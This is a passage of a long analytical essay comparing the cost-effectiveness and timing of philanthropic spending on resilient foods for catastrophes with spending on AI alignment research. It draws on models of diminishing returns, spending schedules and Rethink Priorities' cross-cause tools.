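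His objections are persuasive against anyone who claims to know that risk will fall, but even a modest probability that it will fall is enough to change the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk drops to 0.1% after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 1.7 centuries on average, 17 times as much as if risk were certain to stay high.

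*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, makes a similar argument about constant risk. It compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. If the two are equally credible and Ng's figure is 0.01%, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years under Stern's figure and 10,000 under Ng's. The average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.02% a year, much closer to Ng's figure. But even Stern's figure implies a risk of only about 10% per century, below the 16% in the resilient-food model, so anyone who accepts the 16% still needs risk to fall later.

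### Whether this changes the ranking

Thorstad's argument lowers the value of every basis point of risk removed this century, whether by resilient foods or alignment research. The value of the future still cancels from the comparison, so the argument alone doesn't change which is cheaper. But it does give present lives more weight relative to the future. At a constant 20% risk, humanity would lose five centuries' worth of value in expectation if it went extinct this century. A famine that humanity survived, but that destroyed half of this century's value, would be a tenth as bad. If the future were worth a million centuries, the same famine would matter very little compared with extinction. High later risk therefore favours resilience, because much of the benefit of resilient foods is saving lives in disasters that humanity would survive anyway.

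The reply could favour alignment research if aligned AI is what ends the dangerous period. *High risk, low reward* mentions this possibility but leaves it aside as too complicated for one paper. It helps alignment research less than it seems to, because people also have to survive until that AI exists. Let n be the existential risk from food catastrophes before the transition, q the risk from AI, and S the value of a future with safe AI. The expected value of the future is then:

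V = (1 − n) × (1 − q) × S

Each unit of risk removed from n is worth (1 − q) × S, and each unit removed from q is worth (1 − n) × S. If n is 1% and q, the AI risk, is 5.4%, a basis point of risk removed by resilience work is worth 96% as much as one removed by alignment research. That falls to 71% if q is 30%, and to a tenth if q is 90%, because feeding people after a nuclear war does little for the long-term future if AI will almost certainly destroy them later.

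## How returns fall as spending grows

A basis point costs more as a field uses up its best opportunities. To work out how quickly, Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns for both resilient foods and alignment research, so in either field going from $1 million to $2 million does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. With S for the total spent so far and k for a constant that measures how productive the field is:

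total benefit = k × ln S + a constant

benefit of the next dollar = k ÷ S

The second line is the slope of the first. Once a field has received ten times as much money, its next dollar produces a tenth as much benefit.

Doubling spending from S to 2S costs S and produces a benefit of k × ln 2, so the average added dollar is worth 0.69 × k ÷ S. The first added dollar is worth k ÷ S, and the last is worth half that. The first is therefore worth 1.44 times the average, which is where the factor of 1.4 in the alignment estimate comes from.

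### Why research might follow this curve

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, starts with a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose the solution might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, and each tenfold range is equally likely. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million then adds a one in three chance of solving the problem, and so does raising it from $100 million to $1 billion. Each doubling of spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success.

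A follow-up, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), extends the claim to whole fields with many problems. The argument requires that the problems' difficulties be spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that their benefits be unrelated to their difficulty. If a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, the three groups cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion to solve. Each group costs ten times as much as the one before it and brings roughly the same benefit.

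This assumes that researchers take the easiest problems first. Cotton-Barratt also considers researchers who know which problems offer the most benefit for the money, and researchers who know nothing and work on everything at once. The well-informed researchers still get roughly logarithmic returns over a middle range. For the uninformed ones, returns can fall more slowly. In one of his spreadsheets, with 100 problems that each take 5% more work than the one before, doubling the work from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9. He suspects the difference arises because researchers in the model run out of problems, whereas researchers in real fields tend to find new ones.

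Some of Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern. New drug approvals in the United States follow it too, although Cotton-Barratt concedes that there may be other causes. Both examples count discoveries or drugs, so they could miss a rise or fall in how much each one is worth.

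If a field's output can be measured, so can its k. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medical research whose funding grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase in total funding then adds 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy. Reductions in existential risk can't be measured this way, so estimates of k for both alignment research and resilient foods come from asking people.

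### Where the curve breaks down

Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic approximation to fail early and late in a field's development. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in young ones. Under square-root returns, each doubling of spending produces 41% more progress than the previous doubling. Resilient foods are clearly a young field, so the square-root pattern may apply to them, although the study counted first-rate contributors, which is only a rough measure of progress.

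Denkenberger and colleagues' survey data can be used to check whether returns are roughly logarithmic, though they don't do this themselves. They asked what share of the long-term loss ALLFED's work had already prevented, as well as what a future programme would achieve. For nuclear war, the mean answer was that ALLFED had prevented 4% for less than $1 million, while a further $100 million or so would prevent 30%. On these estimates, the first million did about 13 times as much good as an average million in the programme would. If returns are logarithmic and $1 million has already been spent, the next dollar does about 21 times as much good as the programme's average dollar, which is a broadly similar ratio.

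Sandberg's estimates don't fit the assumption of logarithmic returns. He estimated that the work so far had prevented 0.4% of the loss, and that another $40 million would prevent 20%, or 0.5% per million. If about $1 million had already been spent, that money did no more good per dollar than he expected from the next $40 million on average. Yet the logarithmic assumption makes the next dollar ten times as good as that average. If the next dollar were only as good as those already spent, the expert version's 100-fold advantage over alignment research would shrink to about 8-fold. Past spending may have been well under $1 million, which would make the early work look better, but probably not ten times better.

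Fixed costs are one reason why early money might achieve little, as Bates objected. ALLFED puts the cost of an experiment on growing crops in a chamber that simulates nuclear winter at $100,000. Fixed costs of this size hardly matter in a $100 million programme. Fixed costs matter more if the smallest useful investment is a pilot plant, or a team large enough to keep its researchers. A donor can account for them by estimating the cost of each project as a whole.

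A shortage of skilled people lowers the returns to money, but they stay logarithmic unless there is a hard limit on the number of capable people. Suppose that each time funders double a field's budget, salaries rise by 25%, so the field gets only 60% more researchers. If returns to researchers are logarithmic, this gives 0.68 times the benefit of doubling the number of researchers, so k is about a third smaller. Once a field reaches a hard limit, extra money only raises pay. Denkenberger and colleagues think work on resilient foods could expand quickly because funders could hire people with existing skills, such as biofuel engineers who know how to turn plant fibre into sugar.

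Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because the benefit would come all at once. If alignment depends on one idea, the money spent before and after that idea would achieve very little. A donor who doesn't know when the idea will come can still use the curve as an average over the possibilities, as with a single problem.

### How much of the result comes from this step

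The average advantage of resilient foods, 20-fold in the survey version and 10-fold in the expert version, doesn't depend on the shape of the resilient-food curve, because the inputs describe the effect of the whole programme. The curve produces the figures on either side of it. If S starts at $1 million and ends at $100 million, the first dollar is worth 21 times the average and the last is worth a little over a fifth of it. Applied to the average of 20, that gives 430 and 4.3, close to the published 400 and 6. (The preprint's text puts the next dollar at 5 times the average in the survey version and 3 times in the expert version, but its table has 20 and 10, which match the formula.)

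The average ratio of 20 still compares the average dollar spent on a new resilient foods programme with the next dollar spent on alignment research, a field that already has $3 billion. Comparing averages for both makes the advantage smaller. If alignment research also has logarithmic returns, and spending is counted from $10 million, its average dollar up to $3 billion is worth 5.7 times its next one. Resilient foods are then 3.5 times as cost-effective as alignment research in the survey version and 1.8 times as cost-effective in the expert version.

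If returns are logarithmic, alignment research would be more cost-effective than resilient foods at equal levels of spending. The survey's 6-fold advantage for resilient foods compares them at $100 million with alignment research at $3 billion. At $100 million, alignment research would be 30 times as productive as at $3 billion, and so five times as productive as resilient foods. Doubling spending on alignment research therefore does five times as much good as doubling spending on resilient foods, but it costs 30 times as much, which is why resilient foods have the advantage per dollar.

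The same numbers imply a budget at which an extra dollar for resilience is only as good as a dollar for alignment research. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, and the 100 millionth dollar is 6 times as good as a dollar of alignment research, the advantage disappears at $600 million. In the expert version, the programme costs only $40 million on average and its last dollar is 3 or 4 times as good, so the advantage disappears at $120 million to $160 million. Starting instead from the expert version's 100-fold advantage at $1 million gives $100 million.

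Beyond that point, a donor who wants to remove as much risk as possible should fund both resilient foods and AI alignment research, in proportion to their k values. Resilient foods would get one-sixth of the money in the survey version and 3% to 5% in the expert version.

### A flatter or a steeper curve

Economists often describe diminishing returns with a single number, η. The value of the next dollar is proportional to S^−η, where S is total spending. η is 1 for logarithmic returns and 0.5 for square-root returns. Open Philanthropy treats grantmaking as logarithmic by default but has used 0.375 for GiveWell, according to the forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. The low value suits GiveWell because large health programmes can spend a lot more before their results get much worse.

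The table shows the survey version recalculated for three values of η. The first three columns of results keep the average advantage at 20 and start the count at $1 million. The last column instead keeps the published 6-fold advantage at $100 million.

| Curve | Advantage of the next dollar | Advantage of the 100 millionth dollar | Equal at (average fixed at 20) | Equal at (6-fold at $100 million) |
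|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter (η = 0.5) | 110 | 11 | $12 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 430 | 4.3 | $430 million | $600 million |
| Steeper (η = 1.5) | 1,100 | 1.1 | $110 million | $330 million |

Spending the next million on resilient foods is justified whichever curve is used, since the smallest advantage in that column is 110, but the choice of curve greatly changes how much total spending is justified. The $12 billion figure is also an extrapolation far beyond anything the survey asked about. With returns that flat, a $12 billion programme would probably prevent more than the whole loss, which is impossible, so returns must start falling faster at some point before spending reaches that level.

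The alignment estimate changes little with η. If η is 0.5, the first added researcher is worth 1.21 times the average over a doubling, and the $58 million price rises to $69 million. If η is 1.5, the first added researcher is worth 1.71 times the average, and the price falls to $49 million.

### Spending on resilient foods now

The claim that less than $1 million had gone into resilient foods was already doubtful when the paper came out. By June 2022 ALLFED had received nearly $1.3 million from a single funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to its EA Forum entry. Tax filings on ProPublica's *Allfed Institute* page list expenses of $860,831 in 2023 and $1,016,087 in 2024. The 2022 filing lists no expenses, but ALLFED could still have been active that year, because Cause IQ quotes a disclosure about money that passed through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles another group's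 finances.

ALLFED's income has since fallen. Its revenue in 2024 was $495,036, less than half of its spending. Denkenberger (2025), in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, explains that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had shifted its priorities towards AI safety, and asks for $800,000 to avoid halving the budget. By November 2025, ALLFED had halved its programmes and team and was seeking about $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders to sustain its core staff and most important projects for a year.

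If ALLFED now spends around $500,000 a year, its total spending by late 2026 is roughly $5 million. Some of that went to work on pandemics and loss of industry, and other people have spent money on the same foods for other reasons. Denkenberger and colleagues think commercial work on mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria could easily have saved disaster planners tens of millions of dollars. Counting $30 million of that commercial work would cut the survey's advantage for the next dollar from 400 to about 45. It would also raise the advantage of the last dollar to about 10, because a further $100 million would then double total spending only twice.

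If returns are logarithmic, the advantage of resilient foods halves when total spending on them doubles, and doubles when total spending on alignment research doubles. The next table scales the published figures of 400 and 100 for the next dollar spent. It uses two totals for alignment research, the paper's $3 billion and $600 million, which is the middle of the range estimated earlier for technical work up to 2030.

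| Total for resilient foods | Survey, alignment at $3 billion | Survey, alignment at $600 million | Expert, alignment at $3 billion | Expert, alignment at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 400 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| $5 million | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| $100 million | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

At today's spending of $5 million, resilient foods are more cost-effective than alignment research in every column. But someone who expects dangerous AI by 2030 has much less reason to fund resilient foods up to the full $100 million, because the alignment field will have received less money by then and an additional dollar for it is worth more.

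Even these figures overstate the advantage of resilient foods, because the alignment total includes future spending while the resilient-food total includes only past spending. Cotton-Barratt points out that research left undone now will probably happen later, so part of the benefit of funding it today is that it happens sooner. If resilient foods receive another $10 million over 20 years anyway, their total is $15 million and their advantage in the survey falls from 80 to 27. The true figure is between the two, because a nuclear war might happen before the later money arrives.

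In his appeal, Denkenberger says that AI safety should get more total funding than resilience, but that the next dollar for resilience is still competitive. Both claims can be true under logarithmic returns, and the k values in his own paper imply them. He also puts ALLFED's annual needs at less than 1% of what the effective altruism community spends on AI safety. Even the expert version's 3% to 5% would justify a larger share.

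### Allocating in small steps

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, which uses data from March 2026, describes a model that gives each charitable fund its own curve of diminishing returns. The model allocates the budget in rounds of $10 million. Each round goes to the fund where the next dollar is worth most, and the model then lowers the value of further dollars to that fund.

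The worked example is a donor who cares about people in the far future, ignores animals and maximises expected value. With $10 million, the donor gives everything to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund. With $100 million, the donor gives the first round to Sentinel Bio and the second to Longview Philanthropy's nuclear fund. The rounds keep alternating between the two until the seventh and eighth, which both go to Sentinel Bio. In total, Sentinel Bio receives $60 million and the nuclear fund receives $40 million.

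The all-or-nothing result for $10 million depends heavily on the size of the step, because the two funds start with scores only about 1% apart. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version that uses $2 million steps and assumes a total budget of $200 million. With those smaller steps and the same near-tie, a $10 million donor could easily end up funding both. Unlike logarithmic curves, the curves also allow a fund's value to reach zero, after which it receives nothing more.

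Rethink Priorities models every decline in returns with the same sort of curve, whether a fund's later projects are less likely to work or more likely to backfire, though a cautious donor would care about the difference. The model also leaves out how other funders react. If they would have paid for a project anyway, a donor's money only frees theirs for something else. Rethink Priorities expects this to be a smaller problem in small fields, where other funders are unlikely to step in. ALLFED's cuts in 2025 suggest that resilient foods is such a field.

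## When to spend on each

A donor who wants to fund both resilience and alignment research must also decide when to spend. Spending now lets work start immediately, while invested money may grow until people understand the dangers better. A donor could also hold the money for the critical period, the last months or years before AI goes far beyond human ability. The risk of waiting differs between the two causes, because a nuclear war could start next week, while a superintelligent AI can't do harm until somebody builds it. Projects also differ in lead time, the delay between paying for something and being able to use it.

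### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (EA Forum, 2014), Toby Ord argued that the value of an hour's work could vary tenfold depending on when somebody did it. Early researchers can't see far ahead, so they may study the wrong risk or solve a problem that mainstream AI researchers would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

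Other work benefits from an early start. Changing a field's direction helps most before people have spent years working in the wrong one, and people use their training for the rest of their careers. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so adding people later can't make up for a late start, though Ord was least sure of this point.

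He therefore recommended a decade of recruiting, training and setting direction, followed by more direct research on specific risks in later decades. The first decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule the shift to more direct research is now due. A commenter thought some of that research should have started earlier, because interesting research attracts people who want to do research rather than just talk about it.

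Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave another reason to do direct work early. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, but many others will have time to prepare for AI that arrives late. If returns are logarithmic, an extra hour does more good in the scenario that gets less work in total:

value of preparing for early AI ÷ value of preparing for late AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of how well people can aim the work today × (total work before late AI ÷ total work before early AI)

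"Early" meant within 20 years, or by 2035, and "late" meant the following five decades. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three factors, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as preparing for late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

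Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work done today attracts more work later, which helps most if AI arrives late. In that model, preparing for late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for early AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates varied so much that the ratio in the first model ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimate for every factor, to about 150, using the highest.

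### A model of the spending rate

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. The model tracks the funder's money, the stock of safety research, and influence over the companies that build AI. With the default inputs, the equations for money M and research R are:

yearly change in M = investment return × M − spending

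yearly change in R = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03 × R

Influence follows a similar equation but fades faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, and it gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. An S-shaped curve gives the probability of success for each level of preparedness, so extra preparation helps most in the middle of the curve. The program searches for the spending schedule with the highest probability of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive. It also discounts later success by 2% a year, mainly because another catastrophe might come first.

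The exponent of 0.3 is a strong reason not to save up money and spend it all at once. If research doesn't decay, spending $100 million in one year produces 4 units of research (100^0.3), while spending $10 million a year for ten years produces 20. The reason to wait is that invested money grows, by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later.

This table gives the best average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money. The figures in brackets are the relative gain in the discounted probability of success compared with spending 4% every year.

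| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. In their model, funders should spend faster if the discount rate is higher or if returns diminish less steeply. They should spend more slowly if their money grows more slowly, or if they start with so little that they have to save up to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

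Cook chose the default values and says he thought about some of them for only five minutes. He based the starting sum of $4 billion partly on Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, which disappeared within weeks when his company FTX collapsed. When Cook later ran the model with uncertainty about nearly every input, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. So the evidence that funders were spending too slowly is stronger than the evidence for spending 30% a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, an earlier and simpler model, gave a best rate of only 5% a year if AGI was about a decade away.

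The 2022 model also implies that alignment spending is far more cost-effective than Denkenberger and colleagues estimate. Adding $400 million, or 10%, to the starting budget raises the discounted probability of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. If failure means an existential catastrophe, that is about $2.7 million per basis point, compared with $58 million from the average inputs of the resilient-food paper. But Cook and Corlouer ask users to describe only worlds where funders can make a difference. If there were a 5% chance of living in such a world, the cost would be $53 million per basis point.

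### What newer forecasts change

Cook and Corlouer's median dates were 8, 18 and 28 years away when they wrote, which corresponds to 2034, 2044 and 2054 if counted from 2026. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. That date falls between the first two columns of the table, and a straight line between them gives a spending rate of about 23% a year at medium difficulty.

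The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. That is four years away, sooner than any case in the table, so the rate would probably be above 30%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the available money and research have changed since 2022.

Newer forecasts also change Cotton-Barratt's result. With a median arrival date of 2038, AI is about as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following five decades, so the ratio of the two probabilities rises from 0.22 to about 1. With his other median estimates, preparing for early AI is 15 times as valuable as preparing for later AI in the first model and 3 times as valuable in the second. However, those other estimates date from 2015, and only nine years of the early period are left.

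Toby Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of AGI runs from 3 to 100 years, which is too wide to justify planning around a single date. In an August 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he recommends a mix of work that would hold up whether AGI arrived next year or after 2040.

### Why food preparations should come first

Denkenberger and colleagues recommend spending most of the roughly $100 million for resilient foods within a few years, because most of the catastrophes could happen at any time and funders can hire people who already have the necessary skills. They estimate that finishing the preparations a year sooner would raise the long-term value of humanity's future by 0.2% in the survey version and 0.008% in the expert version.

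Instead of spending the money now, a donor could invest it for a year and spend the investment income on alignment research at $58 million per basis point. In the survey version, waiting is better only if $80 million earns more than $1.16 billion in that year. In the expert version, $40 million has to earn $46 million, so the money has to more than double.

If a nuclear war would destroy 1% of humanity's potential instead of Sandberg's 7%, a return of about 15% is enough to justify waiting. That is less than the 20% that Cook and Corlouer assumed for the early years, so someone who expects civilization to recover has much less reason to hurry. The calculation slightly overstates the loss from waiting, because a programme that starts a year later also ends a year later, although transformative AI may have arrived by then.

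Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that resilient foods should get more money than alignment research in the near term. That no longer follows because spending on alignment research has grown. Spending $100 million on resilient foods over three years would come to about $33 million a year, while technical alignment research now costs at least $42 million a year.

They also suggest a way to fund resilient foods first and AI safety later. Governments would have to pay enormous prices for stored food in a catastrophe, so donors could pay for the preparations now in return for a share of what governments save. The donors could then spend that money on AI safety. This depends on governments honouring the contract during a famine.

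### Which projects finish in time

None of these models has an input for lead time. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets research as soon as it spends the money, and Denkenberger and colleagues start counting years of protection without allowing time for construction.

Ord's essay for Forethought gives examples of how long projects take to have an effect. He allows about five years for a book to be planned, written and published and to have an effect. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. On his forecast, a three-year project keeps about 90% and a twelve-year project keeps half. He thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects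 that take five years or more.

The evidence for resilience projects is weaker. Officials might write an emergency plan in months, but a factory must be designed, built and tested. The lead times in the next table are illustrative assumptions, except the ten years for a new research field, which come from a real case.

| Project started now | Assumed lead time | Years of use if AI arrives in 3 years | Years of use if AI arrives in 15 years |
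|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency food plan | 6 months | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| Short training for researchers | 1 year | 2 | 14 |
| National stock of respirators | 2 years | 1 | 13 |
| Pilot food factory | 3 years | None | 12 |
| Doctorate in alignment | 5 years | None | 10 |
| New research field | 10 years | None | 5 |

Spending earlier on resilience adds years of protection, ignoring the expiry of plans and equipment, while spending earlier on alignment gives people more years to do research before the results have to work. If AI arrives in three years, the useful purchases are plans, equipment that suppliers can deliver quickly, and the time of people who need little training.

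If AI arrives in 15 years, there is time to finish every project, but not to delay the slow ones. Starting the new research field five years late would leave no time to use it. The food plan would still provide 9.5 years of protection after the same delay, but a donor who waited would be betting that no catastrophe happens during those five years.

Lead times also weaken the case for resilient foods in a fast takeoff. In the survey version, with five years until AI makes the foods useless, the average dollar spent on them was 0.9 times as cost-effective as alignment research. If preparations take three of those years, the ratio falls to about 0.4. Alignment research then becomes the better choice when the probability of a fast takeoff exceeds 84%, rather than 97%, assuming the foods still give 20 years of protection in a slow takeoff.

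### Saving money for AI researchers

A donor could also wait until AI systems can do much of the research. In the podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought discuss investments that might grow 10-fold to 100-fold, and make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), once an AI system can do a job, a donor can employ as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows, without recruiting anyone.

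But according to the same note, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, funders probably couldn't spend most of their money in time and would have little time to use AI workers before superintelligence arrived. The note therefore suggests that people who can do direct work now should focus on short timelines, while funders may do more good if AI arrives around 2035.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable grants platform Manifund, reports that MacAskill's draft had large donors giving about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30% to 50%. In its example, a donor's $1 billion is half of all giving this year. If the donor waits until that money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' AI stocks will have grown too, and the $10 billion may be a tiny part of $1 trillion in annual giving.

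Whether that makes waiting a mistake depends on how returns diminish. If they diminish within each year, following Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, then a 500-fold rise in yearly giving, from $2 billion to $1 trillion, means an extra dollar does about 1/77 as much good, and growing the money tenfold doesn't make up for the drop. But if only the total spent before the deadline matters, the invested money does ten times as much good, however much others give.

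*Contra MacAskill on saving money* gives reasons to think the year in which money is spent matters. Organisations need time to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors need time to learn which grants succeed. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) adds that some political opportunities will have closed by 2028. These points are convincing for organisations and politics, but less so for research that AI systems could do in a few weeks.

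The more serious objection is that the AI workers may not be available until it is too late to use them safely. According to the Manifund reply, handing an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Cook has since guessed that money will most likely be useless after superintelligence, which he thinks supports giving more aggressively now.

His model with Corlouer includes an optional "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is about six months away. Funders then manage to spend 10% of their money, and ten times as much spending produces only 12% more research, because few people have the access and skills to do it. AI workers could ease that shortage. If returns were as good as in normal years, ten times as much spending would double the research.

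Even with poor returns, the warning raises the discounted probability of success by 36%. It also raises the best rate of spending beforehand, perhaps because earlier research makes last-minute research more productive. Doubling the stock of research before the warning makes the same money produce 23% more afterwards. A donor who wants to use AI researchers later therefore has a reason to fund human researchers now, especially to develop ways of checking the AI systems' work.

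Saving money until the critical period suits resilience work less well. AI systems might design a food factory in a day, but people would still have to build it, and trial crops would still need a season to grow. A commenter on the Manifund reply cites factory pilots and trials of crops in simulated nuclear winter as examples of work with long lead times. The commenter wants them finished well before AGI, because the risk of nuclear war and pandemics may be much higher in the years just before it arrives.

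## What the cross-cause models of Rethink Priorities find

Rethink Priorities has built two models that compare work to prevent extinction with work on global health and animal welfare. Neither compares resilient foods with alignment research, but both compare work on AI with work on biological risk. Both also account for the possibility that a project does harm, which Denkenberger and colleagues left out of their comparison. In the newer model, the ranking of AI work depends largely on the estimate of that harm.

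### How the 2023 model treats an extinction project

The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (Rethink Priorities, 2023) is an online Monte Carlo tool in which users can enter their own estimates. For a project meant to prevent extinction, they enter its cost, the probability that it has no effect, the probability that any effect is good, and the size of the effect. They also enter the yearly risk of extinction in each of several future eras, how fast people spread to other stars, and how many live around each star.

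Each simulation randomly determines whether the project helps, does nothing or backfires, and whether a catastrophe happens. It then counts the years of human life that the project added or removed. Rethink Priorities assumes that a project changes the risk for only a few decades. A commenter objected that a project that helped build an aligned superintelligence might lower the risk permanently. The team suggested setting the risk very low after the next century and treating the project as a small increase in the chance of reaching that period.

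The largest of the tool's example projects was an AI "megaproject". One reader who copied out its default settings recorded a budget of $8 billion to $28 billion and a 97.3% chance of no effect, which fits another reader's complaint that so much money bought only a 3% chance of success. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good, so the project had a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. By default, a portfolio of biological projects costing $15 million to $30 million had a 60% chance of no effect, a 28% chance of helping and a 12% chance of doing harm.

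Yet in the first reader's run, the AI project made no difference in over 99.6% of simulations, and the biological portfolio made none in over 99.9%. A project can lower the risk and still leave most simulations unchanged. If it cuts the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%, only one simulation in a hundred ends differently.

On average, the AI project saved 154 years of healthy life per $1,000 and the biological portfolio saved 132, compared with 21 for charities at GiveWell's funding threshold. Under the settings that penalise risk, the AI project's result fell as low as −56, while the biological portfolio's never fell below zero.

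The near-tie between AI and biology is only an illustration, because it depends on the model's default values. The team had hoped to supply defaults that reflected the best evidence, but its members couldn't agree on them, and it told readers to put "very little trust" in the values. A commenter warned that people would use the defaults anyway, and the team agreed that this was a fair criticism.

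Another commenter calculated that the AI megaproject would cut existential risk by about 0.6% over a century for $8 billion to $20 billion. If this means 0.6 percentage points and already accounts for the chance of failure, each basis point of risk reduction costs $130 million to $330 million. If 0.6 points is instead the reduction when the project works, its 1.9% chance of working raises the cost to between $7 billion and $18 billion. The higher cost is more believable, because the lower one would require the project to remove over 30 percentage points of risk whenever it worked.

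The team defended the low chance of success by arguing that money matters only if alignment is neither too easy nor too hard, and that even then a solution would face political obstacles to adoption. A team member conceded that a few billion dollars would probably have some effect more often than the defaults imply, but said the effect would be good less often than they imply.

### Why 150,000 simulations were too few

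By default, the 2023 model stops after 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. Users who extend the period let people spread through space at a constant speed in every direction. The settled volume then grows with the cube of time, so the total number of years lived grows even faster:

total years lived ∝ speed³ × (time until extinction)⁴

Doubling the speed multiplies the total by 8, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16. Rethink Priorities found that these two inputs affect the value of preventing extinction most.

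With a long future, even the sign of the model's average result changed from run to run. A commenter guessed that a typical project might avert extinction in one simulation in 100,000. If the project changes the outcome that often, and 30% of the changes are for the worse, a run of 150,000 simulations contains an average of 1.5 changes. Such a run has a 22% chance of containing no changes and a 36% chance of containing at least one extinction that the project caused. If that extinction cuts off an enormous future, the average result is negative. Rethink Priorities says the average result stabilizes only after billions of simulations.

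The commenter proposed calculating the chance of averting extinction separately from the value of the future, then multiplying the two. That would work well for comparing AI with biological risk, because the value of the future cancels out. But the method requires the two to be independent. Rethink Priorities points out that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands quickly, their expected value might be massively negative.

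Another commenter thought the defaults undervalued the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The length of the future matters less when comparing two extinction projects, but it still affects the result. Over a 1,000-year horizon, much of the value of the biological projects comes from preventing disasters that most people would survive. A longer future gives more weight to extinction, which probably favours AI work. The model also omits permanent losses other than extinction, including some that alignment research is meant to prevent, such as a lasting dictatorship run by AI.

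### From projects to funds

On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a model to divide them among other charitable funds. The same model runs the Donor Compass, a quiz that recommends a split based on the user's beliefs. Rethink Priorities covered eight funds at launch, three of which work on extinction risks: Sentinel Bio, Longview Philanthropy's nuclear weapons policy fund, and its frontier AI fund.

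The model simulates each fund's results thousands to millions of times to get a distribution of benefit per dollar. It then scores the distribution under one or more worldviews. A worldview is a set of assumptions about how much different benefits matter, how much the distant future counts and how to treat risk. In the version that used data from 31 March 2026, the score for each kind of benefit was:

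score = moral weight × sum over six periods of (benefit in the period × weight on the period)

Rethink Priorities considers a donor who ignores animals and gives the years after 500 a weight of 0.10. GiveWell's fund scores about 12,900 for the lives it saves, nearly all of them in the first five years, and about 20,000 once better health and higher incomes are included. The extinction funds add around 10³² years of life after year 500, so they score around 10³¹. Even without its benefits before year 500, Sentinel Bio would outscore GiveWell at any weight above about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. Someone who merely has doubts about the distant future would never choose a weight that small, so in practice a donor either ignores that period or lets it determine the ranking.

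### Why the scores turn negative

The risk profile determines how the model turns a fund's distribution into one number. A risk-neutral profile takes the ordinary average. The "upside sceptical" profile counts outcomes in full up to the 97.5th percentile and gives better outcomes rapidly falling weight:

weight = exp(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (percentile − 97.5))

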